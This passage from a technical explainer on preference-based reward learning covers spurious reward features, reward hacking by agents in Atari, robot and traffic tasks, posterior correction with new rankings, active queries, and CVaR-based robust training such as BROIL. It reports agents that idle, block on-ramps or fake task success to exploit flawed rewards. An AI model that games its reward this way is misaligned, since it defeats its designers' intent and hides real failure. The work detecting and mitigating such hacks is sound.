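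Ensembles can also miss errors that their members share. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ten networks on a simple curve with one hard-to-learn stretch, where the predictions were systematically wrong but the networks disagreed very little. They recommend treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

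### Spurious features

Held-out rankings can miss a bad reward, as they did with the spinning robot arm. Tien and colleagues found similar failures in two other robot tasks. They made a trained expert act at random for anywhere between 0% and 100% of its steps, labelled pairs of the resulting runs by true reward, and trained on all the pairs among 40, 120 or 324 runs. That gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how often it succeeded:

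| Task | Test accuracy, most pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the training runs brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

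More comparisons helped with feeding but did little for the other two tasks. In the reaching task, the policy's true return fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326, although test accuracy rose. More data also helped the learned reward on a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Other changes had mixed results. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused an input that does matter. Larger networks brought no consistent benefit. Mistakes in the labels made results worse, as did a penalty for leaving the training data. The change that helped with scratching was an extra input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

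Tien and colleagues tested single reward networks, so their results don't show whether several learned rewards would have disagreed. Later experiments suggest that this depends on the task. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to pull the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. Networks trained on camera images ordered every familiar pair correctly, but only 5.3% of pairs after the researchers swapped the colours. That figure is an average over three training runs, so no run can have exceeded 16%. An ensemble of these networks would have agreed on the wrong cube almost every time.

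Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found more disagreement between reward networks. In some of their grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Since the agent usually stops at the goal, calm water predicts success in the training data. Over five training runs per method, some networks learned the real goal and others learned the spurious one, and the methods differed mainly in how often each outcome occurred. An ensemble might have exposed the error.

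Both studies found that the kind of feedback mattered more than the amount. Hwang and colleagues added short reasons to the labels, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the network to attribute each preference to the stated reason. When the network learned four tasks at once, its accuracy on the pulling task after the colour swap was 98% with reasons and 59% without. In a simpler version of the experiment, raising the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 without adding reasons helped only marginally. Chen and colleagues used the uncertainty of a Bayesian network to choose which runs to rank. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, but the statistical evidence is weak because there were only five training runs.

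Language-model rewards have similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length and style among the features that can affect a learned reward without affecting the true one. Response length plays much the same role here as survival time does in Atari.

### The false alarm in Breakout

Breakout also produced the opposite error. The MAP policy scores 401 points, about ten times as many as D. It has the highest mean return of the six policies tested in that game, 98.2, and by far the lowest bound, −370.2. This combination identified the idle agent in Beam Rider, but here the best player has it. Someone who chose by the bound alone would pick D and give up 360 points per game, which is the *forgone performance* of a cautious rule.

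Brown and colleagues suggest a likely reason is that the best demonstration scored only 32 and none reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings therefore can't rule out a reward under which the player should hit only the lower layers.

The effect follows from how the spread depends on the feature counts. If Σ is the covariance of the weights across the posterior, then the variance of a policy's return is

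$$\mathrm{Var}(w^{\top}\Phi)=\Phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Phi$$

Rankings reduce Σ only in the directions in which the demonstrations differ, so a policy with large feature counts Φ in other directions has a large variance. The variance is the same for Φ and −Φ, so it does not indicate whether the new behaviour is good or bad.

Suppose a policy earns 10 from familiar bricks and also breaks 20 bricks in a layer that no demonstration reached. If the weight on those bricks is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the policy's return is either 30 or −10, and its 5% lower bound is −10. The bound would be the same whichever weight was correct, so a low bound is a poor reason to reject a policy, though it is a good reason to inspect it.

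Outperforming the demonstrations doesn't always cause a false alarm. In Enduro, the policy trained on the posterior mean reward far outscores the best demonstration, and it has the highest bound of all. This is probably because the rankings already showed that passing more cars is good, whereas reaching the top of the wall in Breakout was new.

### Comparing runs of equal length

Differences in episode length caused much of the trouble in Seaquest, and the simplest check is to remove them. The documentation for the software library "imitation" strongly recommends evaluating imitation and reward learning methods only in fixed-length tasks, because the end of an episode can leak information about the reward.

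Brown and colleagues did this for a second hack in Beam Rider. An earlier version of Bayesian REX, without all the pre-training tasks, had produced an agent that kept pressing left and then right. This held its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time. The researchers compared the first 2,000 steps of this agent's play with those of two others:

| Policy | Mean return | 5% lower bound | True score |
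|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true game score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Left-right hack | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

Both measures rank the hack last. This is better evidence for the method than the idle agent, because the hack arose in training and wasn't designed for the test. But the ranking probably depends on the cutoff at 2,000 steps. If the agent kept behaving the same way, its feature counts and bound would grow in proportion to the length of the game. After about 6,200 steps, its bound would match the 31.5 that policy D gets for a complete game.

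The other two policies are ranked in the wrong order. The MAP policy gets almost twice the mean return of the policy trained on the true score but less than a third of the points, possibly because it was trained on a reward from the same posterior used to evaluate it. Cutting games short also puts the MAP policy at a disadvantage, because it scores slowly but survives. Over complete games, it averages more than 5,000 points. Since survival can be valuable, it makes sense to look at complete games too.

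Human play in Space Invaders shows the effect of length more directly. One author played in eight different ways, and the researchers evaluated both the complete runs and the first 600 steps of each. The scores are for the complete runs, and the return columns give the mean and then the bound:

| Behaviour | True score | Steps | Complete run | First 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 / 89.2 | 47.8 / 22.8 |
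| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 / 25.9 | 34.6 / 15.0 |
| Fires rapidly without moving | 210 | 638 | 44.3 / 18.6 | 40.9 / 17.1 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 / 20.6 | 33.0 / 13.3 |
| Keeps moving, never shoots | 0 | 722 | 45.1 / 19.8 | 31.3 / 11.9 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 83.0 / 39.0 | 32.4 / 13.8 |
| Fires but tries to miss | 0 | 867 | 66.0 / 29.9 | 30.0 / 11.3 |
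| Seeks enemy bullets | 0 | 266 | 0.5 / −13.2 | – |

On complete runs, hiding and deliberately missing both rank above every behaviour except good play. On runs of equal length, the three behaviours that score the most points rank highest, but the second and third are swapped. The player who hides still gets about two thirds of the good player's mean return.

Cutting the runs works better than dividing each run's total by its length, which would leave hiding (0.088 per step) ahead of shooting two columns (0.077). The player who hides gets 0.05 per step in the first 600 steps and 0.15 after that without shooting anything, probably because the learned features include something that changes as the game goes on.

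Brown and colleagues report no equal-length results for the no-op policies in Seaquest and Breakout, so the only option there is to divide each bound by the number of steps. The no-op policy's bound per step is then below policy A's in both games, though only narrowly in Seaquest (0.008 against 0.010). Division does not remove the false alarm in Breakout, where the MAP policy still has a bound of −0.04 per step.

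### Probe policies and inspection

A second check is to evaluate deliberately bad policies. A practitioner can be sure an agent that never acts is useless without knowing the true reward. Other simple test policies repeat one action, act at random or end the game as quickly as possible. Hacks from earlier training runs, like the left-right agent, are especially useful because they can reveal weaknesses nobody thought of.

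If a useless probe gets a higher bound than a policy known to be competent, nobody should use the bound to approve new policies until the problem is fixed. In Seaquest, the no-op policy would have given this warning right away. In Breakout, the warning is weaker because the no-op policy's bound is higher only than that of policy A, which is barely competent. The probes should also include at least one good policy that plays in an unfamiliar way, because bad probes can't show how often the test gives false alarms.

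Someone should also watch the runs, because a person can recognise an idle submarine or a spinning robot arm in seconds. They should watch the policies with the highest bounds as well as the suspicious ones, since the Seaquest hack had the highest bound of all. In long games, the sample should include footage from late in the game.

When a video doesn't make the reason for a verdict clear, inspecting the reward function may help. Tien and colleagues used *saliency maps*, which show how much a small change in each input would change the reward at each step. In the feeding task, the map showed that the reward kept rising as the spoon moved in one direction, when it should have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. Bayesian REX allows a simpler version because its rewards are weighted sums of features. One can take the sampled rewards that give a policy its lowest returns, multiply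 each weight by the matching feature count, and find the features that lower the total most. Watching the moments when those features are large should help a person judge whether the policy is doing something harmful or merely new.

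## Correcting the posterior with new rankings

When the test gives a doubtful verdict on a policy, a person can often settle the matter by watching one run. In Bayesian REX the correction has four steps:

1. Show the person a run of the policy and ask where it belongs among the existing demonstrations.
2. Pass the run through the feature network and store its feature counts with the others.
3. Add the new labels to the likelihood and run the sampler again, which takes about five minutes. The features stay as they are.
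4. Test every policy again, including those that passed before, because the new samples can change any verdict.

Brown and colleagues tried this in Breakout and Seaquest, where the first verdicts were wrong. In Breakout they added one run of the MAP policy, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one run of the no-op policy, ranked below them. If they labelled every pair, the number of labels rose from 66 to 91. Each of the last two columns gives the mean return and then the 5% lower bound:

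| Breakout policy | True score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 / 3.7 | 8.7 / 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 / 6.2 | 26.3 / 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 98.2 / −370.2 | 606.8 / 289.1 |
| No-op | 0 | 41.2 / 1.0 | −5.0 / −13.5 |

Both measures now rank all six policies in the order of their true scores. In Seaquest, the researchers added a single 3,000-step segment of the no-op policy:

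| Seaquest policy | True score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 24.3 / 10.8 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 53.6 / 24.1 | 3.7 / 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 56.0 / 25.4 | 3.8 / 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 55.8 / 25.3 | 3.2 / 1.5 |
| No-op | 0 | 2,471.6 / 842.5 | −321.7 / −578.2 |

The no-op policy drops from first place to last, but D, which has the highest true score, now ranks below both B and C. The three true scores are close, so the mistake is small. D's mean return also fell by 94%, which suggests that most of that return had been a reward for staying alive.

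The Breakout result may be cleaner because both added runs were very long, at roughly 8,800 and 7,000 steps. No simple bonus or penalty for time can put one of them at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. The Seaquest segment was longer than the average game played by any of the four checkpoints, so penalising time was one way to satisfy the new labels. When adding a long hack to the ranking, it is worth also adding a good run of similar length, if one exists.

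These corrections were easy because the labels came from the true game scores, although anyone could tell a game worth 401 points from one worth nothing. The researchers also re-tested the policies whose runs they had just added. The new results show that the sampler can fit the labels, but not that it would now detect a different hack.

The negative returns also seem to conflict with the prior, which excludes any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. The no-op run had become the worst demonstration, yet the no-op policy averages −5.0 in Breakout, where its games hardly vary. The second round of sampling probably either dropped this restriction or applied it to the original worst demonstration. Anyone repeating the correction should do one or the other deliberately, because a prior that rules out negative returns for a hack would weaken the correction.

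### Why one run can overturn the posterior

If the weights w rank two runs in the wrong order by a large margin M, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the label a probability of about e^(−βM). Feature counts are totals over every step, so a very long or unusual run can produce a very large margin.

In the four-reward example, suppose someone adds an idle run with feature counts (100, 0) and ranks it below all three demonstrations:

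| Candidate | Weights | Return of idle run | Likelihood of the new labels | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.6, 0.8) | 60 | below 10⁻⁷³ | 0.384 | 0.000 |
| b | (−0.6, 0.8) | −60 | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.472 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.692 | 0.366 | 0.528 |
| d | (0.8, −0.6) | 80 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 0.024 | 0.000 |

The idle policy's mean return falls from 11.4 to −28.3, while the honest policy's falls only from 6.3 to 5.2. A single label placing the idle run below the first demonstration changes the odds between a and b by a factor of about 10²⁵, whereas the original label between the first two demonstrations changed them by a factor of only 1.2. The new labels still don't show whether survival is bad (b) or merely worthless (c).

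In Seaquest, before the correction, an idle step earned an average reward of 0.025, so 3,000 of them earned about 74, compared with 24 for a typical game by policy A. Under that average reward, a label ranking the idle segment below such a game has a probability of about 2 in 10²². Few of the old samples can have fitted the new labels, so reweighting them would have left too few to use, and the sampler had to run again.

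Ranking a run at the top corrects the posterior in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a Breakout policy that breaks 20 bricks in an unfamiliar layer, the return was 30 or −10, depending on whether those bricks are good or bad. Ranking that run above one worth 10 reduces the odds that the bricks are bad to about 2 in a billion and raises the lower bound from −10 to 30.

A wrong label changes the posterior as much as a correct one. If someone mistakes an unfamiliar but good way of playing for a hack, their label would eliminate the correct rewards, because with β = 1 the model assigns almost no probability to an error of that size. Using a short segment limits the damage, as does lowering β when the person is unsure of a label.

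### Choosing what to ask

Brown and colleagues chose the runs in both games by hand. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule for choosing queries automatically in tasks where an expert can demonstrate the right action. For each state and each sampled reward, the program computes how much worse the current policy does than the best possible policy when starting from that state. It then takes the 95th percentile of each state's losses and selects the state where that percentile is highest. The person either gives the correct action there or watches a run from that state and marks the good and bad parts. The program then samples the posterior again and repeats these steps until the highest 95th-percentile loss is below a chosen limit.

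A rule that selects questions by uncertainty about the expert's actions can waste them on choices that don't matter. In one small grid, every route from the rightmost squares crosses a blue square, so learning more about blue can't improve the policy there. Under an older rule of this kind, the agent asked about blue twice. Under the risk-aware rule, it asked about blue once and then about yellow, which it could avoid.

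On random 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware rule reduced the policy's loss faster than the older rule or random questions. When people marked good and bad parts of runs, another method learned more per question by maximising information about the reward, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware rule. The risk-aware rule's advantage over random questions was small on these grids and larger where only a few states were informative. On one such grid, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

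The researchers also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. From 50 random table layouts, the robot chose the one with the highest 95th-percentile placement error and asked for a demonstration. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller errors than choosing layouts at random.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that under this rule, the loss from a state may be due to a bad choice much later in the run, where a question would be more useful. Its method instead uses the loss from a single action, V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), and seeks the demonstration that should reveal most about where this loss is large. If this loss is below ε(1 − γ) in every state, the policy's total loss is below ε, because discounted losses of that size add up to at most ε. The method has a guarantee that holds even if the expert makes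 mistakes, but only for tasks with a finite number of states.

A query rule can also select demonstrations for uncertainty that no answer can reduce. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that selects runs in which the expert's actions are hard to predict. Their grid had a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert chose among them at random. The rule therefore repeatedly selected demonstrations from the jail, which gave no information about the reward. Selecting demonstrations by the information they were expected to give about the reward avoided the problem.

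Bayesian REX can't use the risk-aware rule directly because it never computes V*. A simple substitute is to show the person the policy with the largest gap between its mean return and its lower bound. In Breakout this would have selected the MAP policy, whose gap was 468, and then the no-op policy. In Seaquest it would have selected the no-op policy, even though the lower bound had ranked that policy first. Its gap was 1,629, compared with about 30 for D.

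### Deciding when to stop

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the bound on loss into a stopping rule. It divides the loss by the gap between optimal and random play:

$$\frac{V^{*}_{R}-V^{\pi}_{R}}{V^{*}_{R}-V^{\text{random}}_{R}}$$

The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one that is no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the 95th percentile of this result, corrected for the limited number of samples, is below a threshold.

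Trinh, Chen and Brown tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on a grid, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and a route around lava. They compared the rule with two simpler ones, one that stops when the policy no longer changes and one that stops when the policy matches held-out demonstrations. On the grid and the driving task, the new rule was almost always right about whether the policy was good enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Waiting for a stable policy took slightly fewer demonstrations on those two tasks but was wrong much more often, because a policy can stop changing while it is still bad. Letting the robot choose the states with the risk-aware rule reduced the share of states it needed by a further 13%.

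The rule stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, it needed demonstrations in 22% of states on the grid and 25% in the driving task, while the simpler rules needed between 45% and 69%. The participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second version of the rule stops when the policy is very likely to beat a known baseline by a chosen percentage. This suits ranked demonstrations better because it doesn't require the best possible return. But both versions rely on the posterior, which can be wrong. In Seaquest, nearly every sampled reward originally ranked idling above policy D, so a rule comparing the two would have accepted the idle agent without more rankings.

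### Repairing a hand-written reward

The Atari corrections stopped after one round. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) repeats the cycle. Its method, PBRR, starts from a single flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and refits g to all the preferences so far. Nobody has to know the hack in advance, because training on a flawed reward tends to produce it.

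A preference between two runs doesn't show whether to raise the reward of the better one or lower that of the worse one. PBRR favours the second option by adding a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\mu\Big[\underset{\text{right order}}{\text{mean}}\big(g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big)+\underset{\text{wrong order}}{\text{mean}}\;g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\Big]$$

"Right" and "wrong" refer to how the original reward orders each pair. The penalty discourages changes on pairs the original reward got right, and changes to the better run on pairs it got wrong. The weight μ shrinks as correctly ordered pairs accumulate. Without the penalty, the correction tends to reward whatever the reference policy did, and the next agent copies that behavior.

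The four test tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, merging traffic and watering tomatoes on a grid. The original reward in each task could be hacked. In the traffic task, for example, the reward rose with average speed, so the automated cars blocked the on-ramp to keep highway traffic moving fast.

Three of the five baselines were training on the flawed reward while staying close to the reference policy, learning a reward from scratch with an ensemble of five networks, and learning a correction without the penalty. The other two combined reward learning with the constraint to stay close to the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all five baselines in every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task.

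The two rounds used a total of 722 comparisons in the tomato task, 722 in traffic, 3,042 in insulin and 12,482 in lockdowns. The comparisons reuse the same runs, so the 361 in each tomato round involved only 38 runs. With 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the reward learned from scratch still led the agent to stay on one tomato square, because the agent received reward for being there and not for watering new plants.

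The choice of runs to compare also mattered. The baseline without the penalty compared pairs of its own policy's runs, selected by ensemble disagreement. In the tomato task, nearly all these runs headed for a sprinkler that made the plants look watered, so the comparisons provided no information about the rest of the grid. Comparing the hack with different behaviour worked better, and even a randomly initialised reference policy gave similar results.

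### Limits of new rankings

Someone still has to find the hack, as Brown and colleagues did by guessing that the learned rewards might favour idling. PBRR finds hacks by training an agent on each new reward, but each run exposes only the hack the agent happens to discover.

A person then has to recognise the behaviour as bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated all their labels from the true reward. Performance in the tomato task fell when they doubled the noise in those labels, which reduces a judge's accuracy from 90% to 75%. People would probably make more mistakes when harm takes thousands of steps to appear or looks like competent play.

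The features must also distinguish the hack from a good run. If the two have the same feature counts, the new label has probability 0.5 under every w, so it leaves the posterior unchanged. A simple check after resampling is to count how many samples still rank the hack above the demonstrations. If many do, the features probably need retraining with the new run included.

Finally, a new policy may find another hack. Brown and colleagues re-tested existing policies but did not report training an agent on a corrected posterior. In the insulin task, policies trained on PBRR's repaired reward eventually got worse when training continued well beyond the length used during the repair. Every newly trained policy therefore needs testing and monitoring, and each further correction requires another training run. Training the policy cautiously from the start requires no new labels.

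## Training a policy under a pessimistic objective

Rejecting a policy after training wastes the training, and another policy trained on the same mean reward may well learn the same hack. Pessimistic optimisation instead uses the disagreement between sampled rewards during training, by maximising a low estimate of the policy's return. This requires a rule that combines the policy's expected returns, one for each sampled reward, into a single number.

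### The mean, the worst case and a mixture

Bayesian REX trains on the mean return, which is the same as training on the average reward, so disagreement between samples does not affect the policy.

At the other extreme, an agent can maximise its return under whichever reward is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;v(\pi,R_i)$$

Here v(π, R_i) is the expected return of policy π under sampled reward R_i. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with one decision and two possible rewards. One reward pays 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing each action half the time gives an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. The policy with the highest worst-case expected return is therefore random.

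When the worst case is taken over posterior samples, it depends on the number of samples. A reward with a probability of 0.01% has a 1% chance of appearing among 100 independent samples and a 63% chance among 10,000. Once it appears, it can determine the whole policy despite its low probability.

Worst-case training can also do without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from one flawed reward and a reference policy. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the flawed one in the situations the reference policy encounters, and they train against the worst reward that fits this description. The problem reduces to maximising

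$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R]-\sqrt{1-r^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R]^{2}}$$

R̂ is the flawed reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how far the agent's states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. The penalty disappears when r is 1, and when r is 0 the agent can do no better than copy the reference policy.

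In five tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy while relying on a single reward, and its true returns remained competitive. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, because the method optimises worst-case returns. Liu and colleagues worried that such a broad set of rewards would make the agent too cautious, so a second version considers only weighted sums of known features. It had the best worst-case returns over rewards of that form, but it performed worse when evaluated with features missing from training.

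Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise known as BROIL. They contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should be far more cautious than the robot, so their objective has an adjustable setting:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[v(\pi,R)\big]$$

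The mean weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the agent maximises mean return, and at 0 it considers only the worst tail of the posterior. The parameter α sets the size of that tail, and α = 0.95 means the worst 5%.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over that tail. With only a handful of rewards, the tail's boundary usually splits the probability of one of them, and only the part inside the tail counts toward the average.

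In the four-reward example, the honest policy does worst under candidate d, which has a probability of 2.4% and gives it −1. The other 2.6% of the 5% tail comes from candidate b, which gives it 3.2, so its CVaR is (0.024 × −1 + 0.026 × 3.2)/0.05, or about 1.2. The idle policy does worst under b, which gives it −60. Since b has a probability of 22.6%, it covers the whole tail, and the idle policy's CVaR is also −60.

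| Policy | Mean return | 5% lower bound | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 11.4 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Honest | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −1 |

The idle policy scores higher than the honest policy under the mixture only if λ exceeds about 0.92. Even a small weight on the tail is enough to put it below the honest policy, because its worst case is so much worse.

The agent can do slightly better by randomising, as in the two-action example. If it idles in 2.9% of its games and plays honestly in the rest, its expected return is about 1.4 under both b and d, which raises its CVaR from 1.2 to 1.4. A cautious policy can therefore include some behaviour that looks pointless, such as this occasional idling, which protects the agent against candidate d's penalty for shooting. The 2.9% mix remains the best combination of the two policies until λ reaches about 0.93, after which idling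 in every game is best.

The 5% lower bound works for testing a finished policy but is a poor target for training, because it doesn't depend on how bad the returns below it are. If candidate d gave the honest policy −1,000 instead of −1, the bound would still be 3.2, while CVaR would fall to −478. An agent trained on the bound would have no reason to avoid a disaster that appears under fewer than 5% of the rewards.

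The bound is also hard to optimise. Finding the policy with the highest bound is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Maximising CVaR is a convex problem, in which any local peak is also the highest one. This is easiest to see in a formula that avoids defining the tail in advance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-X)_{+}\big]\Big)$$

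The expression (y)₊ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising σ increases the first term, but it also increases the shortfall of every return below σ, which the second term multiplies by 20 when α = 0.95. The objective rises until 5% of the probability lies below σ, so the best σ is the 5% lower bound, and the maximum is the average of the worst 5% of returns. For the honest policy, the objective is −1 at σ = −1, 1.2 at σ = 3.2 and −14 at σ = 7.

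### The linear program

For a task with a limited number of states and known transition probabilities, BROIL can find the best policy exactly. The trick is to optimise how often the agent takes each action in each state instead of optimising the policy directly. Let u(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The expected return under reward R_i is then a weighted sum:

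$$v(\pi,R_i)=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

These frequencies have to be consistent with the rules of the task. The agent can be in state s′ only because it started there or because it arrived from another state (or stayed put), so for every s′

$$\sum_{a}u(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

where p₀ is the probability of starting in a state and P is the probability of moving to s′. Any non-negative u that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy.

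The mean return is already linear in u. The only obstacle is the (σ − v)₊ inside CVaR, which has a kink. BROIL replaces it with an extra variable z_i for each sampled reward and requires z_i to be at least 0 and at least σ − v(π, R_i). Since the objective subtracts z_i, the solver always makes it as small as these limits allow, which is exactly (σ − v)₊. If p_i is the probability of sample i, the full problem is

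$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\,R_i^{\top}u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-R_i^{\top}u,\quad z_i\ge 0,\quad u\ge 0$$

together with the flow equations. (One version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the sum over z_i. This must be a misprint, since the solver could then raise the objective without limit by increasing z.) Everything is now linear, so standard software can solve it. To recover the policy, one divides each u(s,a) by the total for its state:

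$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_{b}u(s,b)}$$

Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards. They cite an earlier CVaR method that took two hours on a grid of similar size. That method solves a harder problem, because it guards against bad luck under a known reward, and chance enters at each step.

### Return or regret

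BROIL can apply CVaR to a policy's return or to its return minus the demonstrator's. The paper calls the second version *baseline regret*, although higher values are better. The choice makes no difference at λ = 1, because subtracting the demonstrator's return lowers every policy's mean by the same amount. It can matter at smaller λ, because the subtraction can completely change the worst tail.

Suppose an agent can reach the exit of a grid by a long route over seven white squares or by a shortcut over three white squares and one red one. The demonstrator crossed seven white squares. Two rewards are equally plausible. Under the first, a white square costs 0.6 and a red one 0.8. Under the second, they cost 0.1 and 1.0. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

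| Route and measure | First reward | Second reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, return | −4.2 | −0.7 | −4.2 |
| Shortcut, return | −2.6 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Long route, minus demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, minus demonstrator | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The shortcut is the cautious choice if routes are judged by return alone, because walking might be heavily penalized everywhere. The long route becomes the safer choice when return is measured relative to the demonstrator's, since it matches the demonstrator's feature counts and so the uncertainty about the rewards cancels out.

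The same thing happened in a small grid that Brown and colleagues designed to be ambiguous. A single demonstration crossed only white squares on its way to the exit and never visited the upper right, where the shortest way out crosses red. They drew 2,000 rewards from a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning posterior and set α to 0.95. With λ = 0, the return-based version took a shortcut through a red square, while the regret-based version avoided red entirely. As λ increased, the regret-based version also began to take shortcuts, and at λ = 1 it took the best one under the mean reward.

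They compared BROIL with a worst-case method called LPAL, which they had to adapt because the original assumes that users know which features are good and which are bad. Without that knowledge, the worst-case reward penalises any difference from the demonstrator's feature counts, in either direction, so the best the agent can do is match them. LPAL avoided red squares, but it moved partly at random to match the counts and did not always reach the exit quickly. BROIL's regret version achieved a better mean and a better CVaR than LPAL across the posterior, though the comparison favoured BROIL because it optimised those two measures directly. The grid still shows that a worst-case method that ignores probabilities can end up only imitating the demonstrator.

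Measuring regret against the demonstrator makes sense when the demonstrator is competent. If the demonstrations are poor, as ranked demonstrations often are, a policy that matches a bad run has no regret. The best run is therefore the natural baseline for ranked demonstrations. A policy can still outperform the demonstrations where the posterior is confident, for example by shooting more enemies if nearly every sampled reward function rewards it, and it stays close to them only where the samples disagree.

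### PG-BROIL

The linear program has a variable for every state and action, which rules out robots and Atari games. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the objective to neural-network policies. Their method, PG-BROIL, modifies policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the agent usually gets from that state. Each round has five steps:

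1. Run the current policy and record the runs.
2. Score every run under every sampled reward, and average over the runs to get an expected return v_i for each reward.
3. Find σ*, the best value of σ in the CVaR formula. The formula is made up of straight segments that meet at the returns v_i, so it is enough to try each v_i in turn.
4. Give every reward a basic weight of λ, and add (1 − λ)/(1 − α) for each reward whose v_i is at or below σ*.
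5. Update the policy using those weights.

In the last step, the weight on the action taken at time t is

$$w_t=\sum_i p_i\,A_t^{R_i}\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\big[v_i\le\sigma^{*}\big]\Big)$$

A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the action's expected return exceeds the policy's expected return from that state under reward R_i. **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This requires no more experience in the task than ordinary training, because the same runs are used for all the rewards.

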